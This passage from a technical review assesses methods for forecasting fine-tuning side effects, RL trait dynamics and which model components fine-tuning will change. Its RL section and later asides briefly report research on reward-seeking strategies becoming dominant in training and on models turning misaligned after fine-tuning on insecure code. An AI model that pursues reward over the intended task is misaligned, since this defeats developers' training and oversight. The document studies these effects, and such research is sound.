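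Leaving out the middle subjects also tends to raise a correlation, though probably not by much here. For Llama, it increases the spread of the changes by 24%, which would raise a correlation of 0.75 to about 0.81 if the relation is linear. A forecaster couldn't choose which subjects to leave out, because that choice depends on the result.

More importantly, the selection leaves out mathematics in all three models. The forecast features are mostly mathematical, so mathematics questions should use them most and have the highest score. Yet mathematics ranked only sixth, seventh and tenth out of 14 subjects by size of change. Including it might have lowered the correlations noticeably.

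Engineering, on the other hand, is always included, and it changed far more than any other subject in every model. A single extreme value can dominate an ordinary correlation. A forecast that engineering would change a lot and all other subjects equally little would correlate with the real changes at 0.92 in Gemma, 0.82 in Llama and about 0.7 in Qwen. In two of the three models, that is at least as good as the prompt score. A rank correlation over all 14 subjects would be a much better test.

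The sizes of the changes in Gemma and Llama also correlate at 0.73 across all 14 subjects, again largely because of engineering. A developer who had already trained one model on LIMO could therefore forecast the changes in another fairly well without examining its internals.

### Whether the sparse features are needed

Zhang and colleagues did compare their score with simpler forecasts for Qwen.

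| Forecast | Needs the fine-tuned model | Correlation with real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the subject's questions | No | 0.03 |
| Sparse features on the subject's questions | No | 0.08 |
| Similarity between the subject and the training data | No | 0.11 |
| Similarity of the model's activations before and after training | Yes | 0.61 |
| Prompt score | No | 0.79 |

In the third row, forecasting from distance to the training data nearly failed, although that distance was a good predictor of misalignment in the experiments of Li, Dai and colleagues. The second row shows that the forecast depends on choosing the right sparse features.

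The table does not include the same two-step score computed on ordinary activations, which would show what the sparse autoencoder contributes. Zhang and colleagues give an indirect reason to expect that score to be worse, because without the autoencoder, the dimensions that solved examples shift are a much poorer match for those that fine-tuning shifts. They also found that sparser features gave better forecasts for Gemma. The correlation was 0.78 with an average of 13 active features and 0.65 with 109, but with so few subjects this difference could easily be due to chance.

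Sparse features don't always do better than plain activations on other tasks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* compares how well the two detect whether a model can answer a question. Probes on the residual stream did better on the kind of data used to fit them. On other data, the sparse features ranged from almost random to better than the residual stream probes.

A good forecast also wouldn't show that the shifted features cause the losses. One could test that by returning the 100 features to their old values while the fine-tuned model answers engineering questions. If its accuracy recovered, that would show that the shifts cause the loss in engineering.

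### Reinforcement learning

The method did poorly when the researchers trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The score correlated weakly with the real changes, and the features shifted by solved examples overlapped much less with those shifted by training. They attribute this to the model learning from its own attempts instead of copying example solutions, which makes solutions written by someone else a poor stand-in for the training. The correlation became strong again when they replaced the forecast features with the 100 that had really shifted. This supports the second step of the method, but using those features requires training the model first, so it saves only the testing.

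Other researchers try to forecast the effects of reinforcement learning from the training process itself. Yuchen's *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found that the dominant part of the weight change grows linearly during training. In tests on 13 models and 10 algorithms, extrapolating from the early steps made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. Extrapolation might fill the gap in the sparse-feature method, because one could train briefly, extrapolate the weights, and see which features shift in the resulting model.

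Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some model traits become more common during reinforcement learning. For example, if a model checks its work in a fifth of its attempts and those attempts earn more reward than the rest, checking should become more common. The paper's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies such selection pressures, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what will earn reward.

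An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. Reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diversity is needed, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. These forecasts are about traits, not school subjects, and don't require knowing which parts of the model produce a trait.

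### Forecasts from a trial run

TuneAhead, Luo and colleagues' method, is the best-tested way to forecast the results of supervised fine-tuning without using a mechanism. It describes each planned run with 24 numbers. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and how poorly the base model predicts its text. The other ten come from a 100-step trial run and include how fast the loss falls and how much the gradients vary. Decision trees fitted to earlier runs use these numbers to predict the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. On 370 held-out runs, the typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the real score.

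TuneAhead has been tested far more than the sparse-feature score, accounts for training settings, and gives its predictions in units a developer can use. But it needs hundreds of completed runs to learn from, and an overall score can hide the side effects that matter. If 14 subjects counted equally, a fall of 10 points in engineering alone would lower the average by only 0.7 points, about half of TuneAhead's typical error of 1.47 points. Predicting each subject separately would avoid this problem, but it would be harder, and the 1.47-point error would no longer apply.

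The trial run can also take as much compute as the training it is meant to avoid. With 817 examples in batches of 256, ten passes over LIMO take about 30 to 40 steps, fewer than the 100 in TuneAhead's trial. For a dataset this small, a developer could fine-tune the model and test how each subject changed. A forecast that requires no training is more useful when the training set is large or there are many candidate datasets to compare.

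*A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* sets out the limits of all such forecasts. Even the best possible forecaster, after a trial run of length c, has an expected squared error of

error(c) = what remains uncertain after watching the whole run + what the rest of the run would still reveal

A longer trial reduces only the second part. Under standard assumptions about the late stage of training, that part shrinks no faster than K/c^α, where K and α depend on the task and the training method. If α is 1, halving it takes a trial at least twice as long, and if α is 0.5, at least four times as long. The trial should therefore stop when another step costs more than the error it removes. If a step costs as much as s units of error, and the second part equals K/c^α, the best length is

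c = (αK/s)^(1/(α + 1))

With α = 1, K = 10,000 and s = 1, this is 100 steps. If each step takes four times as much compute, it falls to 50.

The framework sorts tasks into three regimes. For some tasks, a description of the data and the model is nearly enough for a forecast. For others, a forecaster has to watch a good part of the training. In the noise-dominant regime, most of the uncertainty remains however long the trial run is, so forecasts must fail. This uncertainty exists only for a forecaster who sees summaries such as the loss curve, since someone with the final weights could test the model. The sparse-feature score uses no trial run, so it is subject to both this error and the error that a trial run would reduce.

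### A comparison on equal terms

To show that interpretable features improve a forecast, a study would have to compare them with dataset descriptors and a short trial run on the same models and subjects. Zhang and colleagues did neither comparison. They beat other baselines, which is a reason to run the experiment but doesn't show that the features would outperform these two alternatives.

*Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest in autumn 2026 that shows what a fair comparison could look like. The organisers fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 propensities and measured how the others changed. Outside entrants had to submit their forecasts before the results were public. Each could fill in a table of predicted changes or write a theory, which a language model then converted into a table. Unlike the sparse-feature score, these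 forecasts had to get the direction of each change right as well as its size.

The best entry, Quine, had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the results. Measurement noise limited the highest possible score to about 0.85. Quine left 672 cells blank, and counting those as forecasts of no change lowered its score to 0.28, which put a theory based on human psychology first at 0.30. An entry named PersonaAxes was among the lowest at 0.19. All of these entries beat chance, but the differences between the leading ones were within the margin of error.

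## Forecasting which components fine-tuning will use

A forecast for a subject or a trait doesn't specify where in the model the change will happen. A developer who knew the location could train only the attention heads, MLP layers or individual weights that the new skill needs, which might protect the model's other skills. Researchers usually choose these parts by analysing the model before training, which makes sense only if the same parts will matter afterwards.

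### Why a map made before training can mislead

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, point out that this approach is circular when the model can't yet do the task, because the analysis has to come before training but the mechanism appears only during training. Patching still produces a ranking, since some components always affect the output more than others, but the top-ranked components may just be responsible for the model's wrong guesses. Training only those would freeze the parts the model needs to learn the task.

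*Navigating by Old Maps*, which the same three researchers had helped to write, had already tested this. Chen and colleagues found a circuit for arithmetic in Mistral-7B and trained only its 800 weight matrices, counting those of each attention head separately. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random matrices. With selections of 500 to 4,000 matrices, accuracy was 71% to 76% for the circuit and 72% to 75% for random choices. It did help to choose the matrices from the circuit of a model that had already been fine-tuned, both on arithmetic and on general questions. A good forecast of that later circuit would therefore be useful.

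A map made before fine-tuning may be more reliable for stored facts, because they depend more on MLPs, which change less than attention does. When Chen and colleagues trained the model to forget facts about biology, its error rate on them was 73.6% with the circuit and 71.6% with random parts. For the skill of continuing repeated text, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. The pattern fits their explanation, but a two-point gap is weak evidence for it.

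### From a component's present effect to its later one

The forecast starts from a shortcut for activation patching, which normally needs a separate run for every component. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, estimates the result from gradients instead. The gradient here is the rate at which the model's score for the right answer rises with a component's activation:

effect ≈ (activation on the normal prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient

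Suppose a head's activation is 5 on the normal prompt and 3 on the altered one, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the score. The estimated effect is (5 − 3) × 0.4 = 0.8. Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for every component at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) applied the same idea to the connections between components. This worked better than earlier automated methods for finding circuits.

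Attribution patching holds the weights fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes them. A change in the weights can alter both the activation difference and the gradient, so the estimated effect changes at the rate

slope = (change in activation difference) × gradient + activation difference × (change in gradient)

Chen, Zhu and Wang then need to know which way training will move the weights. They run a very small trial, one pass over 1% of the training data at 1% of the normal learning rate, and subtract the old weights from the new ones. Multiplying this step by a factor K gives a guess at where longer training would lead. They average the slope at the start and the slope at the extrapolated weights:

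forecast = present effect + ½ × (slope now + slope at extrapolated weights) × K × trial step

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and the activation difference and the gradient both equal w. The effect is their product, w², and its slope is w + w = 2w. If the weight starts at 1, the trial step is 0.1 and K is 10, the extrapolated weight is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
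| Static analysis, before training | 1² | 1 |
| Same analysis after the trial run | 1.1² | 1.21 |
| Starting slope only | 1 + 2 × 1 | 3 |
| Forecast | 1 + ½ × (2 + 4) × 1 | 4 |
| True effect at weight 2 | 2² | 4 |

In a real model, the slope is a list with one entry for every weight, and the multiplication becomes a sum over all the weights. The researchers average the forecast over ten values of K because they can't know how far training will go.

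### Where the approximation breaks

The forecast in the example is exact because the slope changes at a constant rate. It would be wrong if the effect rose from 1 at weight 1 with a slope of 2, then stayed constant once the weight reached 1.1. The true effect at weight 2 would be 1.2, but the forecast would be 1 + ½ × (2 + 0) × 1 = 2. Chen, Zhu and Wang expect such errors to matter little, because they only need to rank the components and the errors should all go in the same direction. But a component whose effect grows steadily from 1 to 1.5 would get a correct forecast of 1.5 and rank below the first component, even though its true effect is larger.

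The path training takes through the weights is another source of error. If training stops at weight 1.5, the true effect is 2.25, but the forecast is still 4. With many weights, training can also change direction, so that later steps change weights that the trial run barely changed. The paper justifies the extrapolation with an operator used in quantum mechanics, but the derivation assumes that every step repeats the first, so it can't show that real training follows a straight line.

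When the weights follow a straight line, there is no need to average slopes, because anyone who can compute the slope at weight 2 can also compute the effect there directly. In the example the effect is 2² = 4, and this method is exact whatever the shape of the curve. The equivalent in a language model would be to run attribution patching on the extrapolated weights. Chen, Zhu and Wang compare their forecast with attribution patching on the original model and on the model after the trial run, but not with this simpler alternative.

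The extrapolated weights may also be much closer to the start of training than to the end. Normal training takes steps 100 times as large as those of the trial run, and the largest useful K was about 80. If the steps keep their direction, normal training covers the extrapolated distance on the first 1% of its data. The forecast may therefore work by predicting an early checkpoint. An early checkpoint could still be informative, since in Nadaf's models trained on insecure code, most of the shift towards misaligned answers had happened by step 20.

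Attribution patching can miss components that matter. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens, and *RelP* (2025) reports that the method becomes noisy in deep networks with strong non-linearities. A forecast built on the same estimate will probably miss some of the same components.

### Training only the forecast parts

Chen, Zhu and Wang tested the forecast mainly on Mistral-7B. In one test, they trained the 20% of individual weights with the highest forecasts and froze the rest. In another, they used LoRA and gave each weight matrix a rank between 1 and 32 (8 on average) according to its forecast. The tasks included multiple-choice arithmetic with numbers of two to five digits, and logical expressions that are either true or false. The table gives accuracy after training.

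| How they chose the parts | Arithmetic, single weights | Arithmetic, LoRA | Logic, single weights | Logic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7% | 71.8% | 69.3% | 99.7% |
| Random | 43.8% | 76.4% | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| Static analysis | 55.8% | 83.5% | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| Analysis after the trial run | 87.2% | 99.6% | 92.8% | 100.0% |
| Forecast | 98.8% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The forecast gives the best result throughout, but most of its advantage over static analysis comes from the trial run. On arithmetic with LoRA, the trial run accounts for 16.1 points of the 16.5-point advantage. With single weights, it accounts for 31.3 of 43.0 points, and extrapolation adds the other 11.6. Extrapolation matters more on harder problems, with up to seven digits or six steps, where results get much worse with the other two selections but not with the forecast.

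The baseline without selection, which trains all the weights, is weak. It scored only 15.7% on arithmetic questions with seven options each, where guessing would score about 14%. Every method used the same learning rate, and a different one might have suited full training better. On language-understanding tasks, the forecast improved on static analysis by about one point. In another comparison, the paper lists its own scores on these tasks as exactly ten points lower, so one set of figures must be wrong.

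LoRA ranks based on the forecast also did slightly better on arithmetic than the approach of Wang and colleagues, which uses edges that change during fine-tuning (100.0% against 98.6%). General ability was also slightly better preserved, at 61.5% against 59.7% on a range of benchmarks. For LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B, tested on calculations with five or six steps, the forecast again gave the best accuracy. The time needed to choose components grew faster than model size but stayed among the lowest of the methods tried.

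### How much of the later circuit the forecast finds

High accuracy after training only the chosen parts shows that they are a good place to train, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would have used them, because the other parts couldn't change. To test the forecast, Chen, Zhu and Wang fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four tasks and listed the 50 weight matrices with the largest effects. The next table shows how many of these each method had identified in advance.

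| Task | Static analysis | After the trial run | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated text | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Two-name sentences | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Completing code documentation | 24% | 22% | 28% |

The forecast found 14 to 18 of the 50 matrices, compared with 9 to 12 for static analysis. The model has about 4,000 such matrices, so two random lists of 50 would share about 1%. Static analysis therefore does much better than chance on these tasks, but even the forecast misses about two thirds of the later circuit. For individual weights, the overlap was 30% to 34% for the forecast and 20% to 26% for static analysis.

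Part of the forecast's lead over static analysis may come from the choice of K. The researchers chose each task's range of K by checking which values gave the best overlap with the fully tuned model, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Static analysis had no similar adjustment. They found a rule that could replace this check, with values up to 10 for tasks the model could already partly do and values from 10 to 80 for tasks on which it started near zero. They also trained a small network to predict K from the model's activations, and its choices worked about as well as averaging over ten values. But they trained it on overlaps with tuned models, so it can only help with new tasks after someone has fine-tuned on others.

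These four tasks also don't represent the case that motivated the method, in which the model entirely lacks a skill. For arithmetic, the paper reports an overlap of about 31% for the forecast but gives no figure for static analysis. The reference circuit for arithmetic is also doubtful. If the fully trained model is the one that scored 15.7%, the circuit comes from a model that never learned arithmetic.

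The components selected by static analysis and those selected after the trial run each overlap with the final circuit by an average of 21%. On arithmetic, however, training the components selected after the trial run worked far better than training those selected by static analysis. The two tests used different tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a selection may not need to match the final circuit to be a good place for learning.

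### A circuit from one language, trained in another

*Mechanisms are Transferable* (Nur’aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, January 2026) avoids the circular problem by teaching the model the task before looking for a circuit. Its method, circuit-targeted fine-tuning, adapts a model to languages with little training data, such as Acehnese and Javanese. The model first learns to classify sentiment in Indonesian, a related language with more data. The researchers then look for attention heads that push the output towards the correct label, add the heads that feed those, and train only these heads and the normalisation layers on 25 to 100 examples in the new language.

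The model needs to learn the task first. In a harder test, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the method was unstable when the model had only 50 English examples and stable with 250.

In their first experiments, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, full training on a new language cut accuracy on the old one, Indonesian, from 75.7% to between 38% and 45%. When the researchers trained only 18 selected heads, Indonesian accuracy stayed at about 76%, and accuracy on the four new languages averaged 56.6%, compared with 46.7% for full training. But training 18 heads with almost no measured relevance to the task gave an average of 56.8% on the new languages. The 76% figure for Indonesian comes from whichever of these two selections did better, so it can't be credited to the circuit alone.

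Later experiments with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct include more controls. Each selection in the table has the same number of heads, about 63 on average, and the scores are averages over several training set sizes. Before adaptation, the model scored 49.8% on the new languages and 73.5% on Indonesian sentiment.

| Test after training | Circuit heads | Lowest-scoring heads | Near-zero heads | Random heads outside the circuit |
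|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, four new languages | 54.4% | 53.2% | 50.5% | 53.6% |
| Sentiment, Indonesian | 69.5% | 69.7% | 65.5% | 70.3% |
| Emotions, Indonesian | 40.2% | 32.9% | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Topics, Indonesian | 69.3% | 69.2% | 58.7% | 64.3% |

Of the sets of heads compared, the circuit heads best preserved the two other Indonesian skills, emotion recognition and topics, though the lowest-scoring heads tied with them on topics. On Indonesian sentiment, the task used to find the circuit, random heads outside the circuit did slightly better. Standard LoRA preserved Indonesian sentiment and emotion recognition better than the circuit heads did, but it did worse on topics and on the new languages.

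The normalisation layers, which were trained with all four selections, don't explain why the results are so close. Training those layers alone raised the average for the new languages only to 50.7%. With them frozen, training the circuit heads still raised it to 54.2%, and training the random heads raised it to 53.4%.

### Where a skill runs and where the model can learn it

The circuit heads matter for the task. When Nur’aini and colleagues set these heads' outputs to zero, accuracy fell by 35% on average, compared with 19% for random heads outside the circuit and 4% for the near-zero heads. But training the random heads taught the model nearly as much about the new languages as training the circuit heads did. A model can therefore learn to extend a behaviour through heads outside the circuit responsible for it.

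This is possible because a frozen circuit still processes its inputs and passes gradients back to earlier heads, which can learn to give it useful signals. For example, an earlier head might learn to respond to an Acehnese complaint by writing the same signal that the Indonesian word for "disappointed" already produces. The circuit would then use that signal to classify the complaint, with no change to its weights. Heads elsewhere could also learn to raise the correct label's score directly.

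Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that whether to train the circuit heads or the near-zero heads depends on the distance between the languages. Training the circuit heads worked better for Acehnese and Buginese, where the Indonesian-trained Qwen model scored lower at the start, while training the near-zero heads worked better for Javanese and Minangkabau, where it scored higher. The idea is reasonable, but with 100 examples the differences were 0.7 to 1.3 points on tests of 400 texts. With smaller circuits, training the circuit heads worked better for all four languages.

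*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a similar separation between where a single fact seems to be stored and where editing it works best. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and located each one by disturbing the name of its subject and restoring the activations at one group of layers at a time. They then edited one layer to make the model give a false answer, and compared the edit's success with how strongly that layer had seemed to hold the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the fact's measured location raised this to 94.8%. Even when they changed the editing problem to resemble their way of locating facts, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing a layer by the fact's location.

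A perfect forecast of the later circuit would therefore show where the mechanism will form, but it would not settle which parts to train. Even when a mechanism already exists, the best parts of a model to change can differ from the parts that produce the behaviour.

### How much is understanding

The forecast depends little on the mechanism the model has before training. Chen, Zhu and Wang found that even for the highest-ranked components, the present effect was at least ten times smaller than the term added by extrapolation. The components can be ranked without knowing what they do. Ten components accounted for nearly 90% of the total forecast effect. The ranking was also stable when the researchers repeated the trial run with other data or random seeds, presumably because the gradients keep pointing to the same few components.

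The slope reflects the task as well as how fast the weights are moving, because it tracks a component's effect on a particular contrast between prompts. The size of a weight change leaves out this information about the task. That may matter, since the parts of the misaligned Qwen model that changed most were not the ones that drove its behaviour. Comparing the slope with a ranking based only on the size of each component's weight change in the trial run would show how much the task information adds.

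*Navigating by Old Maps* also favours gradients. Chen and colleagues trained only selected parts of the model and measured how much the arithmetic circuit changed. It changed less when they selected the parts with any of three gradient-based methods (1.27 to 1.31) than with a method that learned which edges to keep (1.55). They take this as a sign that gradients anticipate the later mechanism. But only one of the gradient methods used the same circuit framework as the edge-based method, and it was no more accurate (73% against 74%) despite the smaller change.

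Circuit-targeted fine-tuning relies more on an explanation, because the researchers choose heads that contribute to the right answer and check this by disabling them. Tuning these heads instead of random ones outside the circuit raised scores by 0.8 points on the new languages, 4.1 on emotions and 5.0 on topics, but lowered them by 0.8 on Indonesian sentiment. The explanation helped more to limit side effects than to learn the new task.

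Neither method predicts what the new mechanism will compute. Todd and colleagues came closer in their work on months, where they based the design of the training target on the circles on which the model places numbers.
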